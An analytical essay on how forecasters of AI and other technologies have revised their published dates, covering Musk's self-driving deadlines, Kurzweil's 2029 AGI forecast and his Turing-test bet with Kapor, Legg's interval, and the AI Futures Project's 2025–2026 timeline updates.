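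AI Impacts (2015), a research project, removed duplicates and other problem entries from the database and found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI similarly far in the future. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait was only 0.13. AI Impacts treats this similarity as weak evidence that new information had little effect on people's dates. The evidence is weak because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The predictors had also chosen to speak publicly, and AI Impacts found that their dates were roughly a decade earlier than those given by similar people in surveys.

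Even if every predictor had put AGI exactly twenty years away, that would not prove they were irrational. A constant yearly chance of about 3.4% gives a median wait of 20 years, however long people have already waited. Someone who believed this in 1960 would have given about a 10% chance to AGI still being absent in 2026, so the long wait since then would be unlucky but not extraordinary. They would also have needed an 80% interval running from 3 to 66 years ahead. With only one date per prediction, nobody can tell how many predictors were that uncertain. The database also mostly compares different people in different years, so it provides little evidence about whether individuals kept postponing their own dates. Kurzweil and Shane Legg, for instance, kept theirs fixed for many years.

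Fusion power has a similar reputation for always being a few decades away. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022, 47 years after that deadline, a laboratory for the first time got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. But forecast dates for fusion don't always slip as fast as time passes. In 2016 the managers of ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, planned to start running it on its full deuterium–tritium fuel in 2035. In 2024 they moved the date to 2039, but the wait had still fallen from 19 years to 15, as one might hope for a project whose remaining work is largely construction.

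### Elon Musk's dates for self-driving cars

Elon Musk's predicted dates for self-driving cars are much harder to justify by the passing of time alone. In October 2014 Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, expected that by 2023 a person could fall asleep in a car and wake up at their destination. Fourteen months later he expected complete autonomy in about two years. From 2018 on, he usually named the current year or the next one.

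| Date stated | Date promised | What Musk forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | About the end of 2017 | Complete autonomy | Missed |
| November 2018 | 2019 | Full self-driving as a general solution | Missed |
| April 2019 | 2020 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | Missed; the first service opened in June 2025 |
| July 2020 | End of 2020 | Basic functions for driving anywhere without a human | Missed |
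| January 2021 | End of 2021 | Cars that drive more reliably than a person | Missed |
| April 2022 | End of 2022 | Cars that match or exceed human driving | Missed |
| July 2023 | End of 2023 | Full self-driving | Missed |
| January 2025 | June 2025 | A paid driverless service in Austin, Texas | Opened on time, but with a safety monitor in each car |
| July 2025 | End of 2025 | Driverless taxis for about half the US population | Missed |
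| July 2025 | 2026 | Owners can add their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet | Postponed in October 2026 to the second quarter of 2027 |
| January 2026 | End of 2026 | Driverless cars across a quarter to half of the US | Eight metropolitan areas in two states by early December |
| December 2026 | End of 2027 | Driverless software that works everywhere on Earth | Open |

In April 2025 Musk predicted that there would be millions of fully autonomous Teslas by the second half of 2026. By late 2026 Tesla had a driverless service in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. Sina's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a report on Tesla's shareholder meeting, gives a total of 10 million driverless miles. But on 4 December 2026 Texas, the service's largest market, had fewer than 2,000 fully autonomous Teslas registered. Waymo, a sister company of Google, led the market with more than 500,000 rides a week in about a dozen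 American cities, according to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026).

Tesla owners still have to supervise their cars. In July 2025, Musk said that owners would be able to add their cars to the robotaxi network in 2026 (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own*). Fifteen months later, Tesla's head of AI gave the second quarter of 2027 for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the new promise is also narrower, because an owner's car would drive itself only as part of Tesla's managed fleet and inside the fleet's service areas, most of which cover small parts of their cities. The date moved later while the milestone became easier, so the table understates the slippage.

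Regulation can't explain Musk's whole record, although he has often warned that regulators could delay the cars. Texas allows Tesla to run its own cars without drivers, but Tesla's customers there must still watch the road. Musk also admits to being optimistic about timelines (Fortune, 2024). It was possible for an outsider to forecast the technology. In October 2024 Seth Goldstein, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Fortune that Tesla could start a paid service "on a small scale" in 2025 but doubted that it would be extensive, which is roughly what happened.

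Musk rarely attached probabilities to these dates, but we can estimate how confident he could reasonably have been. Seven of the forecasts in the table (December 2015, November 2018, July 2020, January 2021, April 2022, July 2023 and July 2025) form a sequence in which he made each one after the previous deadline had passed, and all seven failed. Because each forecast took the earlier failures as known, we can multiply a calibrated forecaster's chances of missing. If Musk gave each date a 50% chance, seven misses in a row should happen once in 128 such sequences. At 80%, they should happen once in about 78,000. The chance of seven misses reaches 50% only if he gave each date about 9% or less, which is hard to reconcile with phrases like "highly confident" (January 2021). The milestones varied, so the calculation is rough, but no reasonable adjustment makes the record look like wide uncertainty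 and ordinary bad luck.

Musk became less accurate when he cut his lead time from nine years to two. In 2014 he gave a date of 2023, and fourteen months later he gave 2017. Both dates have passed, but 2023 was closer to the truth.

Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, reports that at the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk was 99% confident that Tesla's driverless system would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Musk was talking about whether the software would work, and trend.at adds that he expected its availability to depend on regulators. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to judge the 99%, estimates the chance of success after *n* failures in a row as 1/(*n* + 2), or 11% after seven failures. Tesla's expansion during 2026 is a good reason to go higher than that, but a system that works everywhere on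 Earth is a much harder target than the ones Musk has already missed.

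## How long-range AI forecasters have treated their published dates

Musk's deadlines came due every year or two, so his revisions are easy to trace. Forecasters of human-level AI have usually chosen dates decades away, so a single forecast can stand for most of a career before anyone can test it. Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999. Others gave dates that have already passed.

### Early dates that failed

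In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first AI programs with Allen Newell and J.C. Shaw, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the passage, in which Simon cites a computer that was designing small electric motors for a manufacturer, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several that could play rudimentary chess. Simon extrapolated from these programs and from how quickly they had appeared. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the prediction.

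The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that lists failed and still-open forecasts, attributes to Simon a 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. This wasn't a revision of his chess forecast, because he made it before the chess deadline arrived and it concerned a far harder event. The website also quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more probably than not exist by 2000. Good's is the only one of these early forecasts with even a rough probability, and it is the easiest to forgive, because someone who gives an event a 60% chance, for example, should expect to be wrong two times in five.

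Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, appears on the list twice. In 1967 he expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. If both quotations are accurate, he shortened his forecast from about thirty years to at most eight, and the narrower forecast failed first and by more. But the second quotation deserves less weight because it comes from an article Minsky did not write. According to *This week in The History of AI at AIWS.net*, the journalist Brad Darrach interviewed him for a piece about Shakey, an early mobile robot.

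According to the Archive, the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident in 1988 that exponential growth in computing would produce computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010. His argument was more careful than Simon's because it rested on a measured trend that did continue, but the date was still too early.

### Vinge's window

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the same hardware trend but gave a range. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the creation of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. To avoid a forecast whose end date kept moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

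Vinge thought his event could come about through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain. A forecaster who allows more routes to an event should expect it sooner, so Vinge's range isn't directly comparable with a forecast of AI alone.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but he didn't put a probability on either. Suppose he meant a 10% chance of each, with the other 80% spread evenly over the years between. If the event has not happened by the end of 2026, 78% of the original probability is ruled out. Of what remains, about 55% falls in 2027–2030 and 45% comes later. Someone who started with this forecast and learned only that the event hadn't happened should no longer be surprised if it came after 2030.

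Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported in November that Silicon Valley's leaders believe the turning point has arrived. They mean that AI now drives change faster than people can keep up with, which is a looser standard than greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge's range was right if the looser standard counts. Otherwise, the range has four years left.

The table puts these forecasts beside those of Kurzweil and Shane Legg.

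| Forecaster | Year stated | Event | Date or interval | Later revision or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | Within ten years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | Within twenty years | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000, more probable than not | Missed |
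| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is substantially solved | Within a generation | Missed, if a generation is thirty years |
| Minsky, quoted in *Life* | 1970 | A machine with average human general intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | Computers pass the Turing test beyond reasonable dispute | 2020–2070 | Replaced by 2029 |
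| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | AGI | 2029 | Still his date in September 2026 |
| Legg | 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% interval 2018–2036 | Mode missed, interval open |

### Kurzweil's change from a range to a single year

Kurzweil's 1990 book gives a fifty-year range for when a computer will pass the Turing test, although some accounts say it forecast a date around 2020. The range appears both in the chapter on the test and in *Chronology*, a timeline of past and future events. In the timeline, Kurzweil lists "2020-2070" for a computer passing the test and adds that this would indicate human-level intelligence.

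In the chapter, Kurzweil put two easier levels before the disputed and undisputed passes of the full test. At the first, which computers had already reached, programs match people in narrow areas such as chess or diagnosing illnesses. At the second, which he expected around 2000, people rely on computers for a wide variety of intelligent tasks. His date range applies only to an undisputed pass.

The date "around 2020" may come from a 1991 magazine column. Kurzweil (1991), in *Machine Intelligence*, imagines a narrator looking back from 2020, when researchers in Texas have just announced an improved conversational program. Minsky declares that it realises Turing's vision, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, remains unconvinced. Kurzweil set this fictional account in the earliest year of his range, so it would be a mistake to read 2020 as his central forecast.

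By 1999 Kurzweil had replaced the range with 2029. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying in January 2026, "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029." His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, still gave ranges for some of the steps toward AGI. According to *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 review in The Christian Science Monitor, he expected scanners to be able to map the entire human brain by 2020 to 2025.

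Kurzweil's move is about the right size for such a large gain in certainty. If he spread his probability evenly over 2020–2070, his mean date was 2045, with a standard deviation of about 14 years. A consistent forecaster who then learned almost the exact date would typically move by about 14 years, and Kurzweil moved by 16.

It is harder to find evidence from the 1990s that could have removed so much uncertainty. Kurzweil's 1990 timeline already noted that computing power per unit of cost had doubled every 18 to 24 months for forty years, so nine more years of the same trend should have made him only a little more confident in it. He had also forecast a computer chess champion by 2000, and the 1997 match supported him. But the chapter had named other obstacles to passing the full test, including advanced language understanding and a vast store of common sense, and neither faster chips nor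 better chess showed when researchers would overcome them. Moravec had also extrapolated from computing power, but his date was 2010 and Kurzweil's was 2029, so the trend can't justify a single year.

In the 1990 chapter, Kurzweil had also calculated that if his own range was right, Turing's fifty-year forecast would prove too short by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. He thought this "not bad" for such a long-term prediction and added that his own might be no more accurate. If the thirty-year forecast he made in 1999 is too short by the same factor, AGI will arrive between 2041 and 2071. Simon's chess forecast had a larger error, as it was too short by a factor of four.

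### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet on his date, against Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur who predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, set the stakes at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit, administers the bet.

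"By 2029" could mean the start or the end of the year. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, settles this in his favour, since a computer has until the end of 2029. The rules require much more than a brief chat. In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours each. Every judge then says which of the four are human and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

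- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- Its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three people.

The second condition is hard to meet, even for a computer that imitates people perfectly. Suppose the judges can only rank the four candidates at random, and each names the lowest-ranked one as the machine. The computer's median rank is then 3 or 4 half the time, and it passes whenever that happens. It occasionally also passes with a median of 2. In total, it would pass nine times in sixteen, or 56% of trials, and fail the other 44%.

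A session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing at least one of three trials and an 18% chance of passing all three. A three-person committee, with one member from each side and a third acceptable to both, has to settle details like this. Kurzweil can also pay for extra sessions before the final one in 2029. These choices could decide the bet even if everyone agrees on how capable the computer is.

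UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that language models have already passed shorter tests, passing as human in conversations of five or fifteen minutes. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objects that this doesn't show they could fool a trained judge for hours. Kurzweil has held to a similar standard when it worked against him. In 2014, after the chatbot Eugene Goostman had supposedly passed a Turing test, he found it lacking and published a transcript of their conversation. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) adds that he expected a long period of dubious claims. He had forecast this in 1990, although he had expected the first such reports in the decade before.

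Outsiders now tend to favour Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) put the bet to users of the forecasting website Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025, 525 of them gave the computer a combined 85% chance of passing. Their median date for a separate test, described as long, informed and adversarial, was May 2029, which leaves a large chance that no computer will pass that test before 2030. The odds depend as much on the details of the test as on expected AI progress.

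Even if he wins, the bet won't show that he was right to name a single year, because he wins the same amount whether a computer passes in 2026 or in December 2029. If the two men staked equal sums, he only had to think that a pass by the deadline was more likely than not.

### Keeping the date while the belief changes

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, forecast that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. He kept that date in later interviews. "I haven't changed at all", he said in the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, and he pointed out that AI experts who had once disagreed now gave similar dates. By his account, when Stanford University gathered hundreds of experts to discuss his forecast, they agreed that it would happen but expected it to take a hundred years instead of thirty.

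In 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that Kurzweil had moved his AGI prediction to about 2032. Marcus published Kurzweil's reply in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (2024): "I have not revised and not redefined my prediction of AGI". Kurzweil defined AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. The confusion came from an interview in which he had discussed AI that writes as well as the best human poets, which he considers a harder target that might take longer.

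Kurzweil held to 2029 as the year a computer would pass the Turing test, but his belief may have moved. In an interview about his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the host of Science Friday asked whether it might happen earlier. Kurzweil saw no reason to change the prediction but said that "it probably will happen sooner than that", which implies a median earlier than 2029. The published year had become closer to a latest date than a best guess, and a reader who tracked only the year would have missed the change.

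His definition of AGI may have changed too. In a January 2026 podcast he described it as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to connect insights across all of them, a standard no educated human meets. The same month, he said that people would not be convinced by AGI in 2026 but might be in 2027 or 2028. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site itmania.hu, reported in September that he still expected AGI around 2029.

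If Kurzweil was very uncertain in 1999 and is much less so now, his date should probably have moved by several years. His published date may have stayed the same because his first estimate was lucky, because he ignored evidence, or because he changed his estimate without saying so, as the 2024 interview suggests. He may instead have been almost certain from the start and had little uncertainty to remove, but then he needed a very good reason for his confidence in 1999.

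Kurzweil's argument has a mixed record so far. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarizes the case he made in his 2005 book. He argued that brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year, that databases of brain information were growing about as fast, and that working models of the brain would follow. With powerful enough hardware, these models would provide the software for human-level intelligence. Cheap computing did turn out to be essential, but the language models that now pass short Turing tests learned mostly from text, and their developers did not need a detailed model of the brain. If AGI arrives on time by this route, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the hardware half of his argument and for insisting that hardware would be enough to make the software possible, but less credit for the mechanism he thought would produce the date.

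If AGI arrives between 2028 and 2030, we should be much more confident that Kurzweil could really date it in 1999. An even spread over 2020–2070 gives those three years a 6% chance. A forecast centred on the middle of 2029 with a standard deviation of 2 years gives them about 55%, or nine times as much. If we had thought there was only a 5% chance that anyone in 1999 could forecast AGI so precisely, his success should raise it to about 32%, which still leaves luck as the likelier explanation.

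Even 32% is too generous, since we would have singled out Kurzweil partly because he was right. Armstrong and Sotala's database contains 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. If the predictors had scattered their dates at random over a century, about six or seven would fall within three years of AGI's arrival, whenever in that century it came, and those predictors would look prescient.

### Scoring Kurzweil's other predictions

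Kurzweil's many predictions about other technologies offer a larger sample than one arrival date. McSweeney (2020), in *Ray Kurzweil's Predictions Persist*, an article for the defence company Northrop Grumman, repeats the website Futurism's figure of 86% for Kurzweil's success rate. Reviewers have long treated his record as a reason to trust his next forecast. The Christian Science Monitor did so in 1999, citing his earlier prediction of a worldwide information network.

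A figure like 86% depends heavily on the scoring rules, such as whether a predicted technology had to appear on time or only eventually. The six entries below from the 1990 timeline show how much this matters. They are among its more concrete entries and are not a random sample.

| Forecast in 1990 | Date given | Has it happened by 2026? | Did it happen on time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world chess champion is a computer | 2000 | Yes | Yes, if beating the champion counts |
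| Telephones translate between callers who share no language | Early 2000s | Yes | No |
| A "cybernetic chauffeur" drives the car | Early 2000s | Yes | No |
| Robotic exoskeletons let paraplegic people walk | Early 2000s | Yes | No |
| A personal computer can answer a large variety of queries | 2010 | Yes | Yes |
| A small number of technicians run the entire production sector | Early 21st century | No | No |

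The lenient scorer gives Kurzweil five out of six, or 83%, while the strict one gives him two, or 33%. They agree on what happened and differ only on whether the date was part of the prediction. TeamDay, for example, credits him with predicting self-driving cars decades ahead, although he expected them about twenty years too early. The strict score is the relevant one for judging his 2029 prediction, because it measures whether he can predict when a technology will arrive.

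Scorers also have to decide how to treat vague entries, such as the timeline's prediction that in the 1990s AI technology would matter more strategically than manpower, geography and natural resources. One person could call this correct because of guided weapons in the Gulf War, as Kurzweil nearly did in his 1991 column, and another could call it obviously false. Forecasters who score their own predictions can resolve every doubtful case in their own favour without being dishonest, because they know what they meant, while an independent scorer has only the text.

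Neither kind of success rate measures calibration, because Kurzweil mostly stated his predictions without probabilities. A success rate also depends on how hard the questions were, so a forecaster can raise it by adding safe predictions. Many of his forecasts rely on the same trend in computing costs. If that trend continues, many of them will come true together, so a long list of successes is weaker evidence than it looks.

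### What should have happened to Legg's distribution

Legg's 2009 forecast is easier to assess because he published a 90% interval, 2018 to 2036, along with his most likely year, 2025. A normal distribution with that interval gives 2025 only about a 7% chance and leaves about half its probability for 2027 and later. Under that distribution, AGI's absence at the end of 2026 is not surprising, though the forecast would look wrong to anyone who had heard only the 2025 date.

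The passing of time should still have changed the forecast substantially. The normal approximation has a median at the start of 2027 and a standard deviation of about 5.5 years. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026 and Legg has learned nothing else, the median moves to late 2030. The 90% interval shrinks from 18 years to a little over 10, running from roughly 2027 to late 2037. Legg's own distribution had a slightly longer late tail, which would make the new median and the end of the interval somewhat later.

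Legg has also learned a great deal since 2009 that should move the median earlier again. Programs can now hold a fifteen-minute conversation that people reliably mistake for a human's, which none could do in 2009, and all three of the August 2026 medians for an Automated Coder are January 2030 or earlier.

After the adjustment for time, Legg's distribution gives about a 29% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. To raise that to 50%, and so return his median to that date, the evidence must be about 2.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it arrives later. This is a modest requirement, and the progress of language models could plausibly meet it. So a forecaster who started with Legg's distribution could centre it on 2028 today without having ignored any evidence, because the time that passed without AGI would have moved the date later and the progress of language models would have moved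 it earlier.

A forecaster who had followed the evidence could not keep both the old centre and the old width of the interval, because most of its early half has passed. Progress in AI also counts against the latest dates, which should narrow the interval further, unless it has revealed new obstacles. Readers can work all this out from Legg's original forecast because he published percentiles, but Kurzweil gave only a single year, so for 27 years his readers have had to guess how surprised he would be by a date of 2035.

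## Revising on new evidence: forecasters who publish every change

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have documented their revisions much more fully than Kurzweil has. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed both men's median dates for AGI since 2018, along with any reasons they could remember for each change. The group has published new forecasts every few months since then.

### Kokotajlo's dates since 2018

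| When | Median for AGI | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Reconstructed from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Reconstructed from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | His statement about a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | His later recollection |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | His statements |
| February 2025 | 2028 | His statement |
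| August 2025 | End of 2029 | His statement |
| November 2025 | "Around 2030" | His statement |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | His published distribution |

On this record, Kokotajlo moved his median 43 years earlier by the end of 2022, then pushed it back about three and a half years by January 2026. The 43-year shift is probably greatly exaggerated, because Lifland, who compiled the list, guessed the 2070 and 2050 dates from the chances Kokotajlo had given on Metaculus for machines matching humans by 2040. Those chances don't show how Kokotajlo spread the rest of his probability, so Lifland had to guess to convert a rise of ten percentage points into a twenty-year move.

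The next shift in Kokotajlo's forecasts, of twenty years, came from a change in the event he was forecasting. In November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would happen by 2030. This is the point at which people lose the ability to change the outcome, and it could come before AGI exists. From August 2021 on, all his medians fall between 2027 and the end of 2030.

Kokotajlo's median dropped from 2029 to 2027 after he joined OpenAI in 2022. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing. They estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. Kokotajlo suspected that he found this convincing because of recent events, such as smaller gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language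 model. He could not cleanly separate the influence of those events from that of the argument.

His next revision followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Both men were watching the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. But he had seen reasonable arguments that models might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025, and they fell well short. Although progress had sped up, it was slower than some of the possibilities Greenblatt had allowed for, so it was still a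 reason to expect AGI later.

### Lifland's dates and five moves in one direction

| When | Median for AGI | Reasons Lifland gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Roughly agreed with another forecaster; distrusted early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | AI beat his expectations on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably fast progress, such as GPT-4, and Ajeya Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly the company of people with earlier dates |
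| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a new model; high scores on research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results of the finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; a trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | First results from a replacement model |

The 2060 date is also a reconstruction. Lifland later recalled that his view had been close to that of Holden Karnofsky, who gave a 50% chance of "transformative" AI by 2060. Transformative AI is not quite the same event as AGI. Lifland also wrote that he had forgotten exactly why he changed his forecast in January 2024 and again in the middle of that year, so the reasons he gives are partly guesses.

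Lifland's first five changes all moved the date earlier. If each change were equally likely to be earlier or later, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. But a consistent forecaster who leaves a long tail of late dates can expect most changes to be earlier. If each change had a 60% chance of being earlier, all five would go in the same direction about one time in 11, and at 70%, about one time in six. However, the passing of time pushes the median later.

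We also single out Lifland because he had a run. Among fifteen forecasters with five changes each, luck alone should produce about one.

Lifland's median moved by 10, 12, 3, 3 and 1 years, which looks like the gradual adjustment that Nordhaus found in economic forecasts. The moves shrank partly because the predicted date was getting closer. The median was about 39 years away in 2021 and six years away in April 2025, so by then a one-year move was fairly large relative to the time left.

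Kokotajlo may also have been taking in news too slowly, but his record is at most a mild sign of it. His median moved earlier four times, then later four times, and then earlier again in April 2026. Six of the eight consecutive pairs of changes go in the same direction, and coin flips would produce at least six matching pairs 14% of the time. Two of the later moves were also tiny.

### When the model changes and the world does not

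Only Lifland's 2022 revision was based purely on test results. Each of his four changes from December 2024 to November 2025 came at least partly from a model he had helped build. A model can legitimately change a forecast, since people rarely work out everything their beliefs imply. But if rewriting the model moves the date, the earlier forecast had not used all the information its author already had, and the next rewrite may move the date again.

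The group's largest rewrite came in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. An interval from such a model should be wide enough to allow for another change of that size. The model's simulations can't account for such a change, because they all share the same assumptions.

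Newspapers reported the new model as a long delay. They compared the old modal year with a new median and often attributed the new forecast to the wrong person. The model's website used Lifland's parameters by default, and the AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. A reader who commented on the group's announcement saw "a 4 year delay from 2027 to 2031" and lost some trust in its forecasting. Lifland's median for automated coding had moved by less than two years, from 2030 to early 2032, and the 2030 date was for a slightly more demanding milestone.

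Another reader asked whether a year of new data should make the forecast more certain. One author replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily go up. If AI seemed to be arriving sooner, the group would probably become a little more confident. If it seemed to be arriving later, the remaining probability would spread over more years, partly because the group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on. This is a sensible consequence of a lopsided distribution, but it means that this group's earlier dates will tend to come with narrower intervals, even when the evidence for an earlier date is no better than the evidence for a later one would have been.

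### January to August 2026

The group's 2026 forecasts cover three successive milestones: the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher, and AGI in the group's top-expert sense. A company would rather rely on a Superhuman AI Researcher alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecasts published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 (January), mid-2028 (April), November 2027 (August) |
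| Automated Coder | Lifland | Early 2032 (January), mid-2030 (April), January 2030 (August) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | 50% chance before 2029 (August), "likely" in 2027 (November) |
| AGI | Kokotajlo | December 2030 (January), about mid-2029 (April) |
| AGI | Lifland | January 2035 (January), about mid-2033 (April) |
| AGI | All the authors | 35–65% chance before 2028 (November) |

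Kokotajlo's January date for AGI and his November date for a Superhuman AI Researcher are more than three years apart, but part of that gap comes from the difference between the milestones rather than a revision of his forecast.

In August, the AI Futures Project also changed the conditions of its forecasts and began to assume that governments would not slow AI down. Until then, the group had not been clear whether its dates allowed for a slowdown, and some authors had assumed they did not. Anyone who had been allowing for one should have moved their dates earlier at that point, even without learning anything new about AI.

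Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four main reasons for April's earlier dates:

- They included results from three newly tested models.
- They switched to a new version of METR's time horizon measurements.
- They shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

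The new models' scores are new facts about AI, the switch of versions is a change in measurement, and the lower requirement is Kokotajlo's judgement. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new version, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and as a result estimated much faster progress.

A rough calculation shows how much each change mattered. If Kokotajlo's late-2029 date was about 46 months away in January, at 5.5 months per doubling he expected a little over eight more doublings. At four months each, these take about 33 months, which brings the date forward by a year. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The result is April 2028, close to the mid-2028 date he published. The group's model is more complicated, but the calculation suggests that about a third of the move came from the lowered requirement,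 which was based on Kokotajlo's impression of one AI model.

The August update reported little change, although both men's medians for an Automated Coder were about half a year earlier than before. Their new preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and so reaches the threshold in May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date partly because its doubling time shortens as AI automates more coding.

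Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after the authors corrected for an unusually strong model. That would bring the simple method's date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months instead, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

### METR's estimate and the November revision

Less than three months later, new evidence contradicted the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used data from inside the company. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between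 March 2024 and October 2025, though its staff would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the index had been rising by about 15 points a year and then rose by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues derived.

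In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. When the group used its model to imitate the *AI 2027* scenario, the same speed-up came around April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implied. The December 2025 rewrite had moved the dates later largely by assuming less of this kind of acceleration.

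A calibrated forecaster should be this surprised one time in 25. The forecasters singled this quantity out because it surprised them, so it would be unfair to judge their calibration from it alone. But the extra confidence they reported in August looks poorly founded. Their three methods agreed on when an Automated Coder would arrive, but that agreement did not test how much AI was already speeding up research. Kokotajlo's August interval for an Automated Coder may still contain the right date.

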